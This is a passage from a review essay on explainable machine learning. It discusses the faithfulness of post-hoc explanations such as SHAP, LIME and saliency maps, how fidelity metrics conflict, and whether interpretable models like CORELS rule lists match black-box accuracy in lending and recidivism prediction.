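*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a standard close to the map test. A surrogate must reproduce every observed output, but it need not represent the black box's true reasoning. The standard would exclude the rule about income but accept the one about renters, even though the latter describes nothing in the model.

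Sullivan suggests that a minimalist idealization may have to pass both tests. That seems right for a surrogate meant to describe the whole model, but too strict for a statement about one refusal, because it would reject the missed payments as an explanation. But the elimination test isn't enough by itself, because it checks only what an explanation leaves out. LIME's weights for the second lender would pass it even though they misrepresent how the details combine.

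Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP risk distorting things that do make a difference. She cites a study in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the black box, and she knows of no experiment that applies the elimination test. Her evaluation is qualitative and assumes that these methods are meant to produce minimalist idealizations, so it doesn't establish how often they fail. As one remedy, she considers using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This might help engineers, but someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and most other people would probably find them confusing.

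Her emphasis on purpose also affects advice about how to get a different decision. She would let a lender omit or distort the main reason for a refusal if it makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision. But good advice has to take account of how one change in an applicant's life might lead to another, as well as how the model works. For example, an applicant might have missed payments, a low income and ten years at her address. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have been approved with a clean record. She moves somewhere cheaper to keep up with her payments, and the lender refuses her again because of her low income and recent move.

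### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together provide this knowledge. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Neither reliability nor faithfulness requires the model to work the same way as the disease, so improving them cannot provide the missing knowledge.

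Oh and Jin begin with a 2021 study of neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The maps were faithful, but the markers predicted illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps alone could not show which features were signs of disease, because that requires knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

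Testing at more hospitals doesn't always reveal such shortcuts. If every hospital available to researchers positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network that relied on posture would pass the same tests as one that relied on signs of disease. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to alter the images or find a hospital that positions all patients the same way, and to do either they would already need to know something about the disease or the patients.

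Oh and Jin then imagine two models that predict every possible case correctly, only one of which works the same way as the disease. A scientist with a faithful explanation of that model would believe something true about the disease, but only by luck, because the other model would have given her equally good evidence for a false belief. Building accepted causal assumptions into the model beforehand doesn't refute this argument, because the knowledge then comes from the assumptions.

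They still think such explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists have other evidence or theory to connect them to the world. *Put it to the Test* is more optimistic. It argues that post-hoc explanations can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when they form a suitable part of the research process.

Oh and Jin's argument affects the use of explanations for scientific discovery and for advice about a future application, which depends on causes outside the model. It does not affect an account of why a lender's model refused someone, which is a claim about the model alone. It also does not count against using explanations to find faults, since the maps revealed that the X-ray networks relied on the markers. Assessing whether a decision was justified can require knowledge of both the model and the world outside it. A faithful explanation can show that the lender's model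 counted a recent move against an applicant, but finding out whether people who have recently moved are more likely to default requires repayment records.

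## How faithful are post-hoc explanations, and can it be measured?

Zerilli, Fleisher and Sullivan defend simple explanations only if they get something right about the model, and Leslie's guidance includes a similar condition. Whether existing methods meet that condition is largely an empirical question. Since 2018, researchers have devised tests that several popular methods failed, and have proved that others cannot reliably do what people often use them for. They have also proposed many ways to score fidelity, but the scores can conflict.

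### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Researchers often chose saliency methods partly because the resulting pictures looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on visual judgment.

One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. The scrambled network has lost what it learned, so a map of how it classifies a picture should look very different from the original. The other test trains a second network of the same design on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. This network can only memorize the shuffled labels, which it reproduces for more than 95% of the training pictures, and it does no better than chance on new ones. If a method draws much the same map for both networks, it can't be explaining how the properly trained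 one connects pictures with labels.

Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, failed because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. The maps from Guided GradCAM, a related method, hardly changed either. An edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, also passed both.

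The researchers could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values. But the map also shows whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and these signs lost all correlation with those in the original map almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers. Someone judging the map by eye could easily take it for a sensible explanation of a network that had lost what it learned in training.

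Passing these tests is weak evidence of fidelity, because a program that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a newer image classifier with its own saliency maps, reports that the maps changed a lot after scrambling. It suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore what the model sees, which the test doesn't establish.

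Failing a sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the modified checks, as plain gradients did, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either method. The researchers knew roughly what a good map should highlight because the pictures were artificial, but nobody has a correct map to compare with for ordinary photographs.

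### Explanations that disagree with each other

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists how they explain predictions. Almost all used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They expected the methods to identify the same main features, in the same order and with the same signs, but accepted different numbers because LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

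The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

This measure can overstate agreement. The COMPAS data they used had only seven features, and they compared the top five, so two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average. Stricter measures also require a feature to have the same rank or sign in both lists.

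For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole regions of a picture, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

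Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. In the loan example, a gradient would give the applicant's missed payments, income and time at her address scores of zero, because no tiny change to any of them would get her approved. The Shapley method gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The zeros correctly reflect that small changes make no difference, and the Shapley values correctly divide the gap between her and the reference applicant. This becomes a problem when software labels both lists "feature importance" and the reader has to choose between them.

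Krishna and colleagues asked another 25 people, from universities and companies, to choose between paired explanations. In about a third of the answers, people chose a method for its theory or because it was newer. In about another third, they chose whichever explanation better matched their intuition, which is the reliance on plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. The paper also reports that 12 out of 14 people (86%) had only personal rules of thumb for resolving disagreements at work, or no way at all. The other two suggested measuring fidelity.

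Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that they are faithful, because two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. It treats the explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks and takes no position on whether they make models transparent.

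### What SHAP cannot tell an applicant

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would help someone get a loan. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that no method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, can be relied on for this. A method is complete, in the narrow technical sense, if the shares sum to the difference between the output and the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get alone.

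The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes something outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the baseline is a lender's past applicants, one applicant with a sufficiently different income is enough. The second is that the model could come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models lack this flexibility, and attributions do describe them correctly.

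Suppose someone uses the attribution to guess which of two ways the model behaves near the case, such as rising with income or falling with it. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognizing one behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of recognizing the other, each taken for the model on which the guess does worst. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution already achieves a total of 1.

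An example with one input shows why. Suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, the applicant earns 30,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the score at 30,000 minus the score at zero. One model's score rises steadily from 0.2 at zero to 0.5 at 30,000 and keeps rising. Another model's score starts at 0.2, peaks at 0.6 at 25,000, falls to 0.5 at 30,000 and keeps falling. Income gets an attribution of 0.3 in both cases, but a pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same method in their general proof. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, they construct a model that has both by adjusting how it behaves further away.

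The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

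Such mistakes could affect medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an input can have an attribution of zero and still change the output sharply.

Despite the theorem, SHAP's shares still divide the total as designed, and someone who wants only that division can use them. For questions about what would happen if an input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as many times as necessary.

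### Scoring an explanation by removing inputs

Rerunning the model is also the basis of many fidelity metrics. Two common ones apply to explanations that cite some of the inputs, such as a few words from a text. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the answer it gave, $R$ the cited words, $x^{R}$ the text with only those words kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the text with those words deleted. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

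$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the cited words alone nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score depended on those words.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the explanation cites "dull" and "disappointing". The probability is 0.85 with only those words and 0.80 without them. Sufficiency is 0.05, which is good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.10, which is poor, because the review also contains words such as "tedious" that carry the same evidence. The explanation cites enough evidence to support the answer but omits much of the rest.

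The table shows the metrics for the two lenders from the earlier examples. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference applicant's values replace any removed details. The first lender refuses people who have missed payments, or who have both a low income and a short time at their address. The second refuses only people who have missed payments and also have either a low income or a short time at their address.

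| Lender and cited details | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| First lender: missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| First lender: income | 1 | 0 |
| First lender: all three details | 0 | 1 |
| Second lender: missed payments | 1 | 1 |

The applicant's Shapley shares were the same for both lenders, but these scores differ. Her missed payments were enough for the first lender to refuse her, though it would have refused her without them too. For the second lender, they were necessary but not enough. The invented reason about income gets the worst possible score on both metrics. "Refuse renters" would also fail, because deleting the detail about renting changes nothing.

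An explanation that cites every detail gets a perfect score on both metrics, so only explanations of similar length can be compared fairly. Sufficiency is also a weaker version of Sullivan's elimination test, because it removes all the uncited details at once, while her test requires the decision to stay the same whichever combination of them is removed.

Infidelity, the third common metric, applies to attributions. It compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that actually happens:

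$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the inputs. A lower score is better. In the loan example, each detail is either replaced or left alone, so the predicted change is the sum of the shares of the replaced details.

The choice of changes can reverse which of two explanations scores better, even when the metric, model and applicant stay the same. Replacing any one of the applicant's details leaves the first lender's refusal in place. If the test replaces only one detail at a time, the best possible explanation therefore gives all three details a score of zero, as if none of them had mattered. Its infidelity is 0, against 0.17 for the Shapley shares. If the test instead uses each of the seven ways of replacing one, two or three details equally often,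 the all-zero explanation has an infidelity of 0.43, against 0.10 for the Shapley shares.

Removing inputs can also produce cases unlike anything the model was trained on. A review with half its words missing may get a lower score because it is garbled, whether or not the missing words were important.

### Why the metrics contradict each other

In a 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted them into 41 groups, and reported no agreed standard for choosing among them. DeepFaith, also from 2025, combines ten metrics in one framework for training an explanation method. However, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

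In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) quote that verdict but offer a different diagnosis. They first prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example, a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which gives every input an attribution and cites the two inputs with the highest attributions.

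| Attributions | Cited inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one metric. The first gives the exact effect of removing each input alone, so its infidelity is zero. But inputs 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the others, so keeping only those two leaves a score of just 1. Deleting inputs 3 and 4 leaves the same two, which is why the third explanation has the highest comprehensiveness. The model is also well behaved, in that adding an input never lowers its score.

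The case shows that the rankings can conflict, but not how often they do. The rankings also don't show whether any of the explanations is good enough. Even the explanation with the best sufficiency loses 13 of the 20 points, so a user who cared about sufficiency might reject all three.

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published metrics differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The loan calculation for infidelity changed only the first choice and reversed the ranking. They conclude that fidelity is "incompletely specified". The metrics share the idea that an explanation should make a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but that claim can take several forms. Someone who cites two words may mean that the answer depended on them or that they were enough to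 produce it. A list of attributions may be meant to predict what happens when inputs change, to rank the inputs, or just to pick out the top few.

On this view, people should first decide what they want to claim with an explanation and then choose a test of that claim. Looking for one correct metric, or averaging several in the hope that their errors cancel out, is a mistake. This seems right for the cases in the loan table, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave different but equally accurate information about the missed payments.

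The argument is less persuasive as an account of fidelity in general. Shanklin and colleagues consider only tests that alter a fixed model's inputs and observe its outputs, so the metrics they examine naturally share an output-based standard of accuracy. They acknowledge that fidelity could instead be defined as matching the model's internal computation, which none of the eight metrics would check. The metrics can reveal that a model relies on an input it shouldn't, but they would always give the same scores to two models that compute the same function by different steps.

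### Fidelity does not follow from plausibility or robustness

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether developers can make explanations faithful by training models to give sensible ones. They used pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of training pictures. They then tried several ways of getting the networks to focus on the clothes. Some penalized a network when its saliency map highlighted areas outside the garment, while another trained it on pictures with everything except the garment removed.

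Penalizing the maps made explanations look much better: the share of highlighting that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures without the misleading correlation rose by at most 1.6 points on average, so the networks had changed less than one would infer from their explanations. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but often made explanations less faithful. When backgrounds matched the clothing 95% of the time, this training made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, yet fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested.

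The experiment measured fidelity by altering parts of the picture in the order the explanation ranked them and checking whether the output changed early and strongly. An explanation that highlights the coloured square can score very well on this test if the network relies on the square. A network that has partly stopped relying on the square may be harder to explain faithfully, because its saliency map can shift to the garment faster than its actual reliance does. The experiment used synthetic pictures and one fidelity metric, so other metrics might have given different results. It still shows that a better model or a more sensible map does not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

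Explanations can also be designed to make a harmful model look harmless, so a company's own reassuring explanation is poor evidence unless someone else can test it.

### What follows for each side

The evidence supports Rudin's distrust of explanations that nobody has checked. Some widely used saliency maps barely depended on the model, and people could not reliably use SHAP to work out which way to change an input. But as a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly, which works on a black box. A readable model would also leave some choices open. The first lender's staff could read both of its rules and would know what an explanation left out, but they would still have to decide whether to tell the applicant one sufficient reason or all the grounds for her refusal.

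These results don't refute Fleisher's defence in principle, since none of them shows that a false but simple account can never provide understanding. But the defence is harder to apply in practice, because a user who doesn't know which of two conflicting methods to believe has no good reason to treat either one's errors as harmless idealizations.

Zerilli requires an explanation to predict the system's behaviour on new inputs, and an explanation built from SHAP scores may fail to do so when it matters most to the person affected. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would make his position more precise. Good sufficiency means that the stated grounds were enough for the decision. Poor comprehensiveness means that there may be other, possibly objectionable grounds, but it doesn't identify them. A reviewer could accept a short explanation with good sufficiency and still ask for more when its comprehensiveness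 is poor.

Leslie's guide and the ICO's draft reasonably call for a faithful account behind every simple one, but this demand needs more detail. If a rule requires only that an explanation be accurate, an organization can choose both the explanation and the metric used to judge it. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-input case, it could publish any of the three explanations and cite a recognized metric on which that one ranked first. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the claim an explanation must contain, the input changes that will test it and how much error is acceptable, as Shanklin and colleagues begin to do for American credit notices. An outside reviewer could then repeat the test without inspecting the model's internals, provided the organization let them run the model.

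## Can interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes?

If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, an organization has little reason to keep the black box and argue about how to explain it. Refusing black boxes when the readable model predicts worse means more mistakes about who gets bail or a loan. Rudin thinks this trade-off between readability and accuracy rarely arises for tables of meaningful data, such as credit records. In slides that the Philadelphia Fed published, she claims that most machine learning methods, including those that use few variables, are equally accurate on such data.

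### Three rules against COMPAS

Her best-known evidence is the short list of rules that CORELS learned from the Broward County data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, used it to predict whether someone would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
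2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

For the accuracy test, $\lambda$ was 0.005, so each extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the training cases. Comparing every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If a finished list already does better, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing is left to search, the best finished list is provably the best possible with the candidate rules, though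 only for the training data.

To test the lists on new cases, the researchers divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part with a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as a prediction of arrest. The standard deviation across the ten parts was almost two percentage points, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that the lists are more accurate. CORELS did about as well with age and prior offences alone, and Dressel and Farid later confirmed this result with a different kind of model.

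COMPAS is a poor test of what complexity can achieve because, according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand and it is not a machine learning model. Matching its accuracy suggests that courts gain no accuracy by paying for a secret formula, but a comparison with complex models is more relevant to the dispute. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, they left seven of the eight at their default settings and gave them yes-or-no inputs, such as whether someone was aged 18 to 20, instead of exact ages. A carefully tuned black box with the full data might have done better.

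The researchers say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions, which may be why so many methods tied. Like COMPAS, the readable rule lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But anyone can see that the lists use only age, sex and past crimes, and can look for the cause of the disparity in those factors. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6.

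### The credit-scoring challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, gave researchers about 10,000 homeowners' applications for a line of credit. The researchers competed to predict, from 23 features, which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin says FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. When it announced the winners, FICO described the task more neutrally, as creating models that were both accurate and explainable.

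A team from IBM won a competition with a model that people could read, made up of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on the toolkit that produced the rules, reports that they were right 72% of the time and that the best model of any kind reached about 74%.

Rudin's group won a separate award for the credit model mentioned earlier. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which sorts the features into groups, calculates a risk score for each group and combines the scores. Within a group, each feature adds or subtracts points depending on the range its value falls in. For example, an "external risk estimate" of 33 adds 1.799 points, while one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The designers also constrained the model so that a better value on this feature can never raise the predicted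 risk, which is a requirement for lending models.

Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. This is hard to reconcile with the figures for IBM's rules, since a difference of two percentage points would mean 200 extra mistakes in 10,000 applications. Both reports could be right, because her group's model is much more flexible than two rules and may have matched the black boxes' accuracy. In that case a lender would have to accept a longer model than IBM's to keep the accuracy.

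The first prize is weak evidence about accuracy. FICO awarded it for the usefulness of the explanations. To measure this, it showed the explanations to data scientists, asked them to predict the model's output and timed them. The data also favoured simple models. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Rudin and her co-authors say that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is meaningful by itself, as all 23 were. One of these features, the external risk estimate, sounds like a risk score itself. If another company calculated it with a secret formula, the interpretable model relied on a black box for one of its inputs.

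### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models. It takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for data that many different models describe about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

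$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model, and $\theta$ is the extra error people will tolerate. If the best model gets 26% of the training cases wrong and $\theta$ is 0.02, every model in the family that gets at most 28% wrong belongs to the set.

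The argument has four steps:

1. A limited amount of noisy data can't single out one best model, so many different models predict about equally well.
2. Simple models are spread among the complex ones, so many complex models have a simple one that behaves much like them.
3. A simple model that behaves much like an accurate model is also accurate.
4. The more accurate models there are, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that at least one has a simple neighbour.

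Rudin says only that a large Rashomon set "probably" contains interpretable models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove versions of the argument under stated conditions. In one version, the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share $r$ of the complex models is accurate, the chance that a sample of $m$ models includes at least one accurate model is roughly

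$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% are accurate. A random sample of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including an accurate one. If only 0.1% are accurate, the sample needs about 5,156 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, because nobody obtains simple models by drawing complex ones at random. Real rule lists resemble one another, so they could all be inaccurate.

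Another theorem assumes two conditions instead of random sampling. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and the errors of any two models must differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as there are separate neighbourhoods that fit inside it.

These conditions assume much of what Rudin needs. Applied to the best complex model alone, they already imply that some simple model $g$ satisfies

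$$\hat{L}(g) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + K\delta$$

however small the Rashomon set is. A larger set provides more simple models to choose from, but someone who doubts that simple models can keep up will doubt that $\delta$ is small for real data.

A model that is simple in the sense these theorems use isn't necessarily readable, either. One class of such models divides the space of possible inputs into $N$ regions and gives a single answer in each, as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many regions, which makes the tree too large for anyone to read.

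Semenova and colleagues conjecture that large Rashomon sets contain simple models in many real applications. They looked for evidence in 38 public data sets, using five algorithms that ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling trees. Wherever the set was relatively large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another. That is a loose standard, since five points would mean 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The algorithms also had similar accuracy on some data sets with small Rashomon sets, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that the set is large.

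Developers should therefore start by running several standard algorithms, which takes little effort. If the results are similar, searching for an accurate model that people can read is probably worth the greater effort.

### Where black boxes have the advantage

Interpretable models match black boxes less often on images and speech. Unlike a column in a credit file, a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing by itself, so the model has to construct its own features. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for these data and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

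Her response is to build some interpretability into the network. She describes a bird-identification network with an added layer that stores parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network classifies a new picture by scoring how closely its parts resemble the prototypes and adding up the scores. She says these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but gives no figures. A birdwatcher can check that the network compared one throat with another, but not why it scored them as similar, because the layers that calculate similarity are as opaque as before.

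Nobody can measure the gap for large language models until researchers settle what an interpretable one would be.

On tables of data, the reported accuracy gaps are small, but people who build readable models measured most of them. Rudin co-authored both the CORELS paper and the study of 38 data sets, and the comparison of 72% with 74% comes from the paper on IBM's toolkit. Rudin argues that there is a bias in the opposite direction, because reviewers reject papers that report small improvements, so researchers tune their own complex methods carefully and neglect simple competitors. That incentive could affect either side, and Angelino and colleagues left most of CORELS's competitors at their default settings. In 2026, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reported a slight advantage for a black box.

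The comparisons on recidivism and credit also predate pretrained models for tables such as TabPFN, which is trained on a vast number of artificial tables before it receives the user's data. A short rule list that matched the accuracy of the random forests of 2017 might not match that of such a model. But no model can recover information that the data lack, so any advantage would probably be smaller for noisy outcomes such as re-arrest than for problems where the inputs nearly determine the answer.

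Rudin thinks that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of readable models. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origins, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a strong reason to build a readable model first. The case for stopping there is weaker because a team could then train a black box on the corrected data, although Rudin reports that the most accurate models her team found were sparse.

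### Do readable models explain themselves?

Rudin says that interpretable models provide their own explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that the reasons people read off such models can contain conditions that made no difference. The original lender's two rules can illustrate this. The following decision tree makes exactly the same decisions:

- Is the income below 20,000?
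  - If yes, has the applicant spent less than a year at the address?
    - If yes, refuse.
    - If no, refuse anyone with two or more missed payments and approve everyone else.
  - If no, refuse anyone with two or more missed payments and approve everyone else.

Suppose a man has three missed payments, an income of 15,000 and ten years at his address. A clerk who follows the tree would tell him, "Your income is below 20,000, you have been at your address for at least a year, and you have missed two or more payments." The missed payments alone were enough to decide the outcome. The other two conditions appear only because the tree tests them first, but he could easily conclude that the lender penalizes people for staying in one place.

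Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the others are. If $v$ is the man's application, $\kappa$ is the model and $S$ is the set, the condition is

$$\kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

They look for sufficient sets from which nobody can remove anything further. The table compares these with the tree's three routes to a refusal.

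| What the tree checks | What is enough for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Income below 20,000; less than a year at the address | Both conditions |
| Income below 20,000; at least a year at the address; two or more missed payments | Two or more missed payments |
| Income of 20,000 or more; two or more missed payments | Two or more missed payments |

Rearranging the questions doesn't solve the problem. If the question about missed payments comes first, the path that leads to refusal for people with low incomes and recent moves also includes having fewer than two missed payments, which is irrelevant to that refusal. If income or address comes first, some refusals for missed payments will include an unnecessary condition. In larger trees, a path can contain any number of unnecessary conditions.

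Rule lists have the same weakness. The CORELS list predicts no arrest for a 40-year-old man with one prior offence because none of its three rules applies to him. Someone working through the list would check his age, sex and record, but his age and record alone guarantee the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees can hardly count as interpretable if interpretability is judged by how short the explanations are. That seems too harsh for a tree with three questions, which is easy to follow. The path is also faithful to the computation, because the model did check the man's address. But it misleads him about what mattered to the output, much like the padded explanations that Zhong, Chen and Rudin allow. Rudin's claim therefore holds for someone who wants to know the steps the model took, but someone who wants to know which facts were enough for the decision needs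 a further explanation.

A readable model makes that explanation easy to calculate. The lender can drop one condition from the path and check every outcome the tree could still reach with the remaining details fixed. If all of them are refusals, the condition was unnecessary. For the man with ten years at his address, the lender can drop his income and then his address, but if it also dropped the missed payments, the tree could approve him. The lender can therefore prove to him that his missed payments were enough for a refusal. With a complex black box, it would usually have to rely on a sample of test cases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that software can calculate such explanations efficiently for several kinds of model widely regarded as interpretable, and give this as a reason to keep using them.

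## Do explanations improve decisions, or is testing the system enough?

A hospital can measure how often a scan-reading model is right without knowing how the model works. Some writers on medical AI conclude that careful testing matters more than readable models or post-hoc explanations. Another view is that an explanation is acceptable if it helps the person using it, even if its fidelity to the model is poor. Both views depend partly on how people behave when they see an explanation, which researchers have studied in experiments.

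### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London uses the history of medicine to argue for testing. Patients have benefited from drugs that doctors didn't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

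Explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying more often than those who did not. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful test results deserve more confidence than the theories that explain them.

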